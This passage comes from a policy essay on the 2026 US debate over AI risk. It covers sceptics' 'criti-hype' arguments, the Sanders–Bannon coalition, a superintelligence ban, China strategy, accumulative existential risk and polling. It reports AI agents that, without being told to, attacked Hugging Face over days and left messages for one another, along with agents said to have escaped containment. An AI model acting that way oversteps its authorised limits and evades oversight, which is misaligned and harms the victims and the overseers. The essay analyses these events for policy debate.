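Some of that evidence comes from people who don't sell AI. Phillips mentions independent academics, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who has warned about the risk to banking systems. He adds that somebody can find extinction implausible and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics allow.

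His logic is sound. A firm that sells burglar alarms has a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk of burglary, so a householder should ignore its brochure and check the police figures. But she would be foolish to leave her door unlocked because the brochure was dishonest. Similarly, if Anthropic would issue its warnings whether or not the danger was real, a listener should leave her estimate of the risk unchanged rather than cut it to zero.

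The list of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, so the millennium bug may have been a real problem that people fixed. And all past predictions of human extinction would have failed even if humanity had survived only by luck, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

Phillips wants the industry to face pressure from both organised labour and state regulation. He also wants the left to stop treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" and blue-collar workers as class traitors.

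### Can a parrot be dangerous?

Seymour bases his case against the forecasts on a philosophical argument about goals. He says a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life, and that it has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. When researchers say that a model "wants" something, they are describing a regular pattern in its output. He argues that people who predict extinction treat that description as a real cause, which can then produce further goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Seymour thinks criti-hype depends on this mistake.

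The distinction is fair, but it matters less than Seymour thinks. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it will give up a piece now to trap your king later, and you will lose whether or not you call that a goal. For safety, the important question is whether a system keeps finding actions that lead to a result, including new ones when something blocks the old ones. The agents in the July attack did this when they got stuck on their tasks. Seymour also says language models don't persist over time. But he describes the software OpenAI put around them to make them act as agents, and with that software they pursued the attack for days and left one another messages.

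Seymour writes that "nothing went rogue" in the attack, because the models did what OpenAI instructed them to do. He quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says that such systems are meant to get round internet restrictions and hack into servers. This is true of the skills involved, but OpenAI had not told any agent to attack Hugging Face. Seymour is more convincing when he says that OpenAI was sloppy because it was competing with Anthropic. This is the race dynamic, and advocates of regulation would agree with him about it.

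Bender's argument has a similar gap. She holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. As Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* points out, "in principle" means that no improvement in a model's abilities could count against the claim. She is therefore defining understanding, not predicting what AI will be able to do. An AI system could be dangerous without understanding anything, just as a virus can kill millions of people. Transformer adds that developers no longer train models only to predict the next word. They also reward them for good answers and for working through problems in steps.

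Ball spends much of his article on consciousness and on what AI companies mean by general intelligence. He thinks they define it as the human abilities that are commercially useful and easy to grade, which leaves out empathy. His criticism is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement that it has achieved general intelligence, but it has little bearing on the danger, because a system with very poor empathy could still be very good at hacking hospitals.

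The sceptics' arguments are stronger against the numerical estimates. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate with no tested method behind it. Nathan Robinson, who publishes the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asked on X how AI would kill literally everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. The usual answer is that an AI system could pay or deceive people into doing the physical work. Nobody has shown a system doing anything close to this, so each step from hacking a company to killing everyone remains conjecture. Robinson does not defend the industry, and in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* he interviewed Lovely about why companies cannot regulate themselves.

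### Does fear sell AI?

The commercial evidence for criti-hype is mostly circumstantial. Seymour observes that apocalyptic talk hasn't hurt Anthropic's valuation, which he gives as $965 billion. Common Dreams concludes that a rogue agent "doubles as a press release", noting that three companies disclosed escaped AI agents within weeks of each other while they were trying to attract stock market investors.

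But investors had reasons other than talk of extinction to back AI companies. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says the companies are selling investors the prospect of replacing workers. In his version of the pitch, your boss fires you, keeps half of your salary and gives the other half to the AI company. If that is what investors are paying for, warnings of extinction add little to what they will pay. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have dismissed doomsday talk, and neither Meta nor Nvidia has had trouble raising money.

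A warning that could lead to a ban is also a poor advertisement. Sanders built his case for prohibition on the companies' own admissions. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and within about two days Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which a marketing department would be unlikely to approve.

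This objection is weaker if the companies never expected a ban to pass. In the spring of 2026 one experienced forecaster put the chance of Sanders's data-centre moratorium at "less than zero". A company could have enjoyed the attention while assuming that Congress would do nothing or pass mild rules that suited the largest firms. That assumption has become riskier since the November elections. If the warnings are mainly marketing, the companies can be expected to tone them down as strict laws become more likely.

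David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call extinction warnings a publicity stunt, because researchers worried about extinction long before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. His testimony, on openparliament.ca, shows that the companies didn't invent the fear. But he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate it to promote their products, which is much of what the more careful sceptics claim.

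### Who counts as an expert

Bender, quoted by Ball in Prospect, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argued that reporters treat industry insiders as authorities whether they promise utopia or predict disaster, but ignore outside critics or invite them on only as sceptics. She wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

Coxon's case supports her. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz criticised him for offering no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that such vague alarm would produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed nothing new about either company, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's work at a laboratory made him a good witness to his colleagues' beliefs but gave him no special ability to foresee the next ten years.

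Outsiders have a different disadvantage, because they cannot examine models that companies keep private. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Transformer that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have tended to move into industry, where the computing power is. Those who stay in universities are therefore more doubtful on average. A reader who listens only to companies, or only to professors, gets a skewed sample of opinion. The remedy that follows from Bender's complaint is a legal right for independent people to inspect the laboratories, which many of those who fear extinction also want.

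### Present harms

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that if governments build regulation around "a future fantasy" they will lose sight of where the real power lies. Seymour makes the same charge. According to a summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he thinks employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even when the machines can't do the work. He also fears that data centres will consume water and energy and then become useless if the investment bubble bursts. He considers sabotage and attacks on infrastructure real dangers too, so he accepts part of the catastrophic-risk case while rejecting the story about superintelligence.

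The complaint is easiest to support when it concerns laws. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and a company could comply with it fully while underpaying the people who label its data. But to show that the law displaced something better, the sceptics would have to show that legislators would otherwise have dealt with wages or data theft. An argument about funding has the same problem. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI as a sign of misplaced priorities, but OpenAI probably wouldn't otherwise have given that money to a union.

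Researchers have run experiments to test whether hearing about extinction makes people lose interest in present harms. Sanders doesn't think people have to choose between the two, since he raises jobs, privacy and survival in the same speech.

Branko Marcetic connects hype to harm more directly in his Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes inexperienced users more likely to trust its mistakes. On this account, hype harms people even if it distracts no one. The argument is strong against people who oversell AI, but weaker against those who say that nobody should deploy these systems yet.

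### The charge that the left neglected AI

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has written that the left "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam works for a company that the left criticises, but Transformer collects evidence for a similar charge. It quotes four publications, including The Nation and The New York Review of Books, that describe chatbots as little more than machines for predicting or rearranging words. One of the four, N+1, predicted in the autumn of 2025 that AI's improvement would soon stall, but it has not. The journalist Singal also complains of "denialism" in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, partly because he finds Anthropic's Claude a competent editor of his drafts.

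Transformer also finds a contradiction in left-wing writing about jobs, between the claim that AI doesn't work and the claim that employers are about to replace everyone with it. The two claims are compatible, because an employer can save money by replacing a good worker with a bad machine, such as an automated telephone line.

The charge is stronger on policy. People who are sure the bubble will burst have little reason to draft laws for what comes after. Doctorow, interviewed in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), concentrates on how to pop the bubble. But a crash could ruin investors and still leave the models, the chips and the people who know how to build more.

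Some of the scepticism was reasonable. Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing People's Policy Project and thinks AI is more than autocomplete, told Transformer that the technology industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on cryptocurrency. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that newcomers hear chief executives warn that their product might destroy the world, see them build it anyway, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

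"Neglect" is also too broad a word. Bender and Gebru were asking for regulation in 2023, and Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike that year and won limits on how studios use AI. Parts of the left did neglect the possibility that the technology would work, but that has begun to change. In September, The Nation, one of the magazines Transformer criticised, published Futrelle's attack on "risk deniers".

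### Protesting together

Cooperation between leftists and AI safety advocates has been awkward. On 28 February 2026 the safety group Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug held a joint protest in Britain. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction from AI. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood generically hostile to big technology companies. He thought allies should be able to set aside deep disagreements, but didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him. This is one man's impression, and a Pull the Plug supporter might have had complaints too.

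Three weeks later, about 200 people marched in San Francisco, compared with around 25 at earlier American safety protests. Most of those the reporter interviewed feared an AI takeover, though several speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. The organisers were delighted to have Sanders's support. But the chief organiser, Michaël Trazzi, said he hadn't tried to hold the largest possible protest. He wanted to persuade Anthropic's employees to support a pause that would take effect if every company agreed to it, a goal that would give a union or a tenants' group little reason to march.

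The groups have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Campaigners against data centres often talk about the centres' water use, which some safety advocates consider a greatly exaggerated problem. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left. Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted.

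There are precedents for an alliance. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. It would give a reprieve to people who live near proposed sites, and more bargaining power to unions, child-safety campaigners and people who fear extinction. But the moratorium would end when Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, and the groups would have to agree on what that law should require.

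## Where founders, progressives and conservatives agree and disagree

Populist conservatives came to the AI debate with an older grievance against the large technology companies. They talk mostly about AI's effects on children, work, faith and national independence. They often demand the same restraint as Sanders or Amodei, but they seldom base their case on the risk of human extinction.

### The conservative case for restraint

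Steve Bannon told an audience in Washington in September 2026 that "we're not doomers" but that AI companies would not get "carte blanche", according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). His complaint is mainly about power and money. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports him saying that the companies have no viable business plan and will ask the American people for bailouts while keeping any profits. This is a populist version of the externality argument that firms keep the gains from a gamble and leave the losses to everyone else.

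Bannon also said that the public can never trust what an oligarch says, whereas Sanders bases his ban on what executives admit about the danger. Bannon clearly fears AI too, and has called it one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. But if executives can never be trusted, their warnings are not evidence, so he must have some other reason for his fear. He accuses the companies of covering up the danger. That charge fits OpenAI's slow response to the July attack better than it fits chief executives who warn of catastrophe in public.

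Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri gives the argument a religious and historical basis. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (2026), he starts with the Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts in 1630 and pledged to live under God's laws. He takes from their leader, John Winthrop, the idea that liberty means freedom to do what is good and just, not freedom for the strong to oppress the weak. He also rejects the view, common in his party, that America grew rich by leaving the market alone, citing Lincoln's Homestead Act of 1862, which offered settlers 160 acres of public land. On this reading, regulating AI would continue an American tradition.

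In another article, quoted in The Lion's *Sen. Hawley*, Hawley wrote that "a country governed by experts is not a republic" and that Americans cannot leave AI to venture capitalists and engineers. People can agree without sharing his theology, and Sanders says nearly the same about billionaires. But the principle applies equally to experts who work for the state. Hawley has sponsored a bill that would make developers submit their models to the government for testing, and the testers would have to be specialists. Citizens can decide how much risk to accept, but they need competent people to estimate it for them.

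Hawley's other demands concern harms that families already face. He wants to stop chatbots from showing children sexual material or encouraging them to kill themselves. He also wants to require data centres to supply their own power and water and to get local residents' approval. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee have introduced legislation to restrict AI in fields such as medicine and banking, Responsible Statecraft reports. Because these measures limit how people use AI, a company could obey all of them while building a superintelligence.

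Religious leaders are more likely to object to the machine itself. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". He also thinks it unnecessary, because less powerful tools could help cure diseases. Hawley says that people are not "raw material" for Silicon Valley because God made them in his image. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, told the same September gathering that people are not tools or means to an end. The two parties share this premise, but it applies equally to manipulative chatbots and uncontrollable machines, so legislators can't use it to decide which to deal with first.

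### The conservative case for going faster

Donald Trump calls the warnings a "hoax". On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, he posted about AI seven times and said all it needs is a strong president. He called supporters of a slowdown "treasonists", the Hindustan Times reports. Bannon mocked this kind of accusation the next day, saying that anyone who isn't an accelerationist now gets called pro-Chinese.

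The attack on Hugging Face was not a "hoax", since OpenAI, the victim and outside investigators all documented it, though the word might fit an exaggerated forecast of extinction. Trump's administration has not been consistent either. Vice President JD Vance said on 15 September that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop unilaterally. Two weeks later Trump signed the White House accord, whose text appears in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It first commits companies to monitoring their models and ensuring that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Trump would have little reason to ask for that if he thought the whole danger was imaginary.

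Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, accepts some safeguards but wants companies to police themselves, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). He told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says a pause "would hand the frontier to China", as quoted in Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026). In City Journal's *America and the AI Revolution*, Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, speaks of an "existential race with Communist China", meaning that the country's survival is at stake rather than humanity's. He also worries about displaced workers and chatbots that exploit children, and he is sceptical of both "doomers" and utopians.

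Whether it makes sense for America to race China depends on how bad a Chinese lead in AI would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 40% to 20% but raises the chance of losing control from 2% to 5%. Racing is then worthwhile if a Chinese lead would be more than 15% as bad as losing control, because the first risk falls by 20 percentage points while the second rises by 3. Someone who expects China to impose a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, will think a Chinese lead is easily that bad, while someone who expects it to be unpleasant but temporary will not.

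Johnson's argument is strongest against a moratorium that binds only Americans. It is much weaker against incident reports or outside audits, which take staff time but don't stop research.

Libertarians also fear their own government. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company sought a promise that officials would not use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Reason opposes both regulation and state control. It wants developers to train models to respect liberty, much as encryption protects privacy whatever officials promise. But encryption rests on well-studied mathematics, while nobody can yet guarantee how a trained model will behave. Reason also recalls the panic over electricity in 1889 and is glad that nobody imposed a moratorium, but electricity killed people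 a few at a time, so engineers could learn from each death.

### Five positions compared

The table sets out what the leading figures in each group have argued. Individuals within a group often differ.

| | Founders who want rules | Risk-accepting progressives | Risk-sceptic progressives | Populist conservatives | Opponents of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main harm feared** | Misuse and loss of control | Loss of control, lost jobs, concentrated wealth | Exploited workers, surveillance, taken data | Lost self-government, harm to children and families | Losing to China, lost growth, an overbearing state |
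| **Who is blamed** | The race between companies and states | "AI oligarchs" and a passive Congress | AI companies and those who repeat their hype | "Oligarchs" and the Chinese Communist Party | Alarmists and would-be regulators |
| **Preferred remedy** | Testing, outside evaluators, pacing | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | Disclosure, labour protections, curbs on company power | Child protection, government testing, executive action | Self-policing and voluntary audits |
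| **Who should decide** | Public agencies or shared industry standards | The public, through Congress | The public, workers and independent experts | Citizens, or the president on their behalf | Companies, with the president in reserve |
| **Policy towards China** | Withhold chips, seek agreements that can be checked | Negotiate a treaty | No common position | Cut it off | Outrun it |

More people share a distrust of the same few companies than share a fear of AI. Both kinds of progressive and the populist conservatives distrust these companies, whatever they think about extinction. The founders share Sanders's fear of losing control, but he wants to take the decision away from them. They would therefore belong to a coalition based on that fear but be the target of one based on distrust of the companies.

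The most important question is who should decide, because whoever gets that power can settle many of the others. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and called on the industry to change course. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, used the same warning to demand that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both had the same danger in mind, and neither disputed the other's facts.

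Allies also disagree about how much to rely on experts and on the president. Sanders wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop the safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's objection to government by experts. On the right, Roy told the September gathering that, unlike Trump, he does not think a strong president is enough, while Bannon wants the president to act alone.

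### Signing the same sentence

The statement that Bannon and Susan Rice both signed appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

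Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who was America's highest-ranking military officer under two presidents. Moore and another evangelical leader, Walter Kim, also signed. Hardin names nobody who currently runs a frontier AI company.

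The announcement mentions lost jobs, lost civil liberties, eroded dignity, national security and extinction, and a person could sign because of any one of them. The signatories also disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

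If scientists agreed that they could build a controllable superintelligence and the public approved, Bengio could support lifting the prohibition. He spoke of what researchers must learn in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore would have to decide whether a safe superintelligence was still immoral. Both support the prohibition for now, but they can keep agreeing only while these conditions are far from being met.

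### Sharing a stage

Eleven months later the institute gathered a similar coalition in person. Nearly 300 people met in a Washington ballroom on 15 September 2026 for the Pro-Human Assembly, which the organisers built around their Pro-Human AI Declaration. Scripps News reported that the speakers included Blackburn, Roy, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

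Some attendees were criticized for taking part. Roy said that Republican friends who believe in free enterprise had "scolded" him for raising these questions. A politician who accepts that kind of criticism probably means what he says, so the assembly is better evidence of real concern than a signature on a website.

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both attacked the "oligarchs". Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would introduce his proposed pause and ban as a bill the following week. But Bannon said, "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," according to Scripps News. His statement contradicts a Hindustan Times report that both men had called for urgent legislation.

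Executive action is quicker because a president needn't wait for Congress. But Bannon was relying on a president who had called the danger a hoax the day before, and the next president could undo an executive order just as quickly. A law would last longer, but Trump could veto it. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) found that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards, but not on what those should be.

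### A treaty with China or a quarantine

The sharpest division at the assembly was over China. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a comprehensive treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev.

In April, Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to a discussion at the Capitol. Xue said it was inaccurate to describe AI as a race between the United States and China. He proposed that the two countries look for "safe zones" where both would benefit, such as safety standards and technical protocols, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Sanders for inviting foreigners to advise on American rules. Bessent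 argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, Responsible Statecraft reports.

Bannon rejected negotiation and wants to "quarantine" China's AI sector by denying it advanced chips, keeping it out of American capital markets and removing Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The last measure could defeat its own purpose, because researchers sent back to China would take their knowledge with them.

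A quarantine can support a temporary American pause but not a permanent ban. Suppose China is six months behind and losing access to chips halves its speed. American companies could then stop work for 12 months, instead of six, before China caught up. After that they would have to start again or accept second place. Sanders needs a treaty because a permanent American ban without one would eventually leave China ahead. Bannon, who told the audience "We need time", can do without a treaty for a while.

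Sanders and Bannon both appeal to the Cold War, Sanders to its arms treaties and Bannon to the containment of the Soviet Union. The United States pursued both policies at once, so narrower versions of them could coexist today. Amodei already combines them by proposing to withhold chips and seek agreements that each side could check. A complete quarantine would be much harder to combine with a treaty, because verification requires technical experts from both countries to work together. Johnson and Sacks have a fair point against anyone who proposes a long American pause without either a treaty or containment.

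### Two routes to the same catastrophe

Progressives have often argued over whether to worry about extinction or about present harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She defines decisive risk as the risk of a sudden large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

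Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then a cyberattack using AI blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

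Suppose a society can survive a shock of size 100, and AI-related damage lowers that limit by 8 each year. A cyberattack of size 50 is survivable in year six, when the limit is 52, but causes collapse in year seven, when the limit is 44. A government could prevent the collapse by making the attack smaller or by repairing the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the second approach, resilience.

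If Kasirzadeh is right, a founder who fears extinction has a reason to oppose mass surveillance, and a progressive who opposes surveillance is also reducing existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton would also have been wrong to tell CNN in 2023 that the ethical concerns Timnit Gebru raises are not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's argument may suit populist conservatives even better, since Hawley already describes a moral fabric that was fraying before AI began to test it.

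The weak step is the claim that society could not recover. Critics object that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted every region. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it. She mentions a weaker version of her thesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk, which is much easier to defend because it doesn't require an irreversible collapse.

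Many sceptics would gain little from either version. They oppose surveillance and low pay because of what these do to people now, whether or not a collapse comes in 2040. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing AI companies over copyright, objects to the stories themselves. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls the focus on science-fiction scenarios the "Skynet fallacy" and says they let people express fear without pointing to realistic policies. Yet he is closer to the founders on the facts than his tone suggests, because he thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from a malevolent machine and accepts that AI systems have already hacked their way out of containment.

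Kasirzadeh turns a dispute over whose concerns are serious into a question about how damage spreads between economies, governments and armies, and she proposes studying it with computer simulations. But the dispute over remedies remains. She recommends central control of advanced AI to address decisive risk, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies monitoring separate sectors for accumulative risk. A government can do both, but it still has to decide which comes first. Sanders's ban on superintelligence would not prevent the disaster in her 2040 scenario, which involves no superintelligence.

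### What could survive the drafting of a law

The most widely shared premise is that AI companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. Amodei, Sanders, Bender, Hawley and Bannon all accept it, for different reasons. None of them would have to give it up if new evidence made extinction look less likely, so their agreement on this premise will probably last longer than any agreement on conclusions.

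*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists policies that follow from this premise: better-staffed public agencies, reliable ways to measure AI systems, outside audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure and clear liability. Arnold and Toner thought that people who fear extinction and critics of present harms could each support these policies for their own reasons. Populist conservatives can too, since Bannon's followers have as much reason as Sanders's to want outsiders to inspect companies they distrust.

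Audits look like the most durable point of agreement. Even the accord that Trump signed requires an independent external auditor and a committee of the company's board to receive the auditor's findings. RedState's writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries such as medical devices, noticed that the accord contains no standards for the auditor to apply. Who writes those standards and what happens to a company that fails to meet them are still in serious dispute, but legislators can bargain over both.

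They will also have to decide what the auditor looks for. A founder may want tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, a sceptic may want to know whose data went into it, and Hawley would probably ask what the model says to children. Brad Carson, the safety advocate, told the Hindustan Times that supporters may have to compromise on scope and on how easily the government can shut down a dangerous model. A narrow bill would lose people who care mainly about present harms, but broadening it would give opponents more to attack.

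A government power to shut down models is harder to agree on than audits, because it appeals mostly to people who think the harm could be irreversible. Libertarians see it as another tool the state could abuse. The founders' request for an antitrust exemption is even harder to agree on. They need the exemption to slow development together, but Bannon and many progressives suspect that they want a cartel.

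A ban on superintelligence has the most famous supporters of any proposal but is the least likely to pass. Its drafters would have to define superintelligence, say when the ban could end and decide what to do about China, and the people who signed the 2025 statement disagree about all three. The definition became more awkward on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Congress can still define the word however it likes in a statute, but opponents could now tell voters that the ban would cover all AI, including the chatbots on their phones.

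## What voters of each party say in surveys

Republican and Democratic voters agree about AI more than their leaders do. In both parties, more than half think AI is developing too fast, and about four in five want safety rules even if they slow progress. But evidence about one of a voter's opinions is a poor guide to the others. Someone can worry about AI, want rules for it, oppose a licensing agency and still choose a candidate because of the price of petrol.

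### How worried people are

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

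Public concern about AI began to grow well before the attack on Hugging Face. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who are more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Pew finished the 3,488 interviews for the 2026 survey two weeks before the attack. Most of the rise among people over 30 came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults is still climbing and has reached 55%.

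Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary widely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face happened between the two polls and may explain some of the difference. The wording probably explains more, because a parent can be very concerned that a child might be hit by a car without thinking it likely. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans already believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

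### What they are worried about

Rogue AI ranked last when Americans chose from a list of fears in a survey YouGov conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Of the 51,993 respondents, all aged 16 and over, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves, 52% about misinformation, and 27% about a rogue AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but critics who accuse it of promoting fear of rogue AI would hardly expect it to publish that ranking.

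The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The foundation's published evidence for the lowest ranking is narrower. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

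That method always puts something last, even if people care about everything on the list. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Their test therefore shows that extinction is a weak reason to sign a petition, not that people dismiss the risk.

Support for AI regulation does not depend on a fear of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was his job, describing an endless train of self-driving trucks on the interstate, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Politicians misread support for regulation if they present it as proof that voters expect extinction or think it would vanish if the extinction argument failed.

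A law confined to catastrophic risk would not address the most common worry, job loss. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the same for protecting workers.

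### Rules in general and rules in particular

In a September 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo*. The figure was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

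Gallup's question is better than most because it includes a trade-off. But it combines AI safety with data security, so someone who only wants their medical records kept private could say yes. This probably did not inflate the result much. A year later, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about independent safety standards without mentioning data, again "even if it slows down AI development", and found 86% in favour and 9% against.

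Gallup also found that 97% of respondents thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind. A legislator can learn almost nothing from this about which rules voters want, because the 97% includes both people who want superintelligence banned and people who would be content with a law against fraud.

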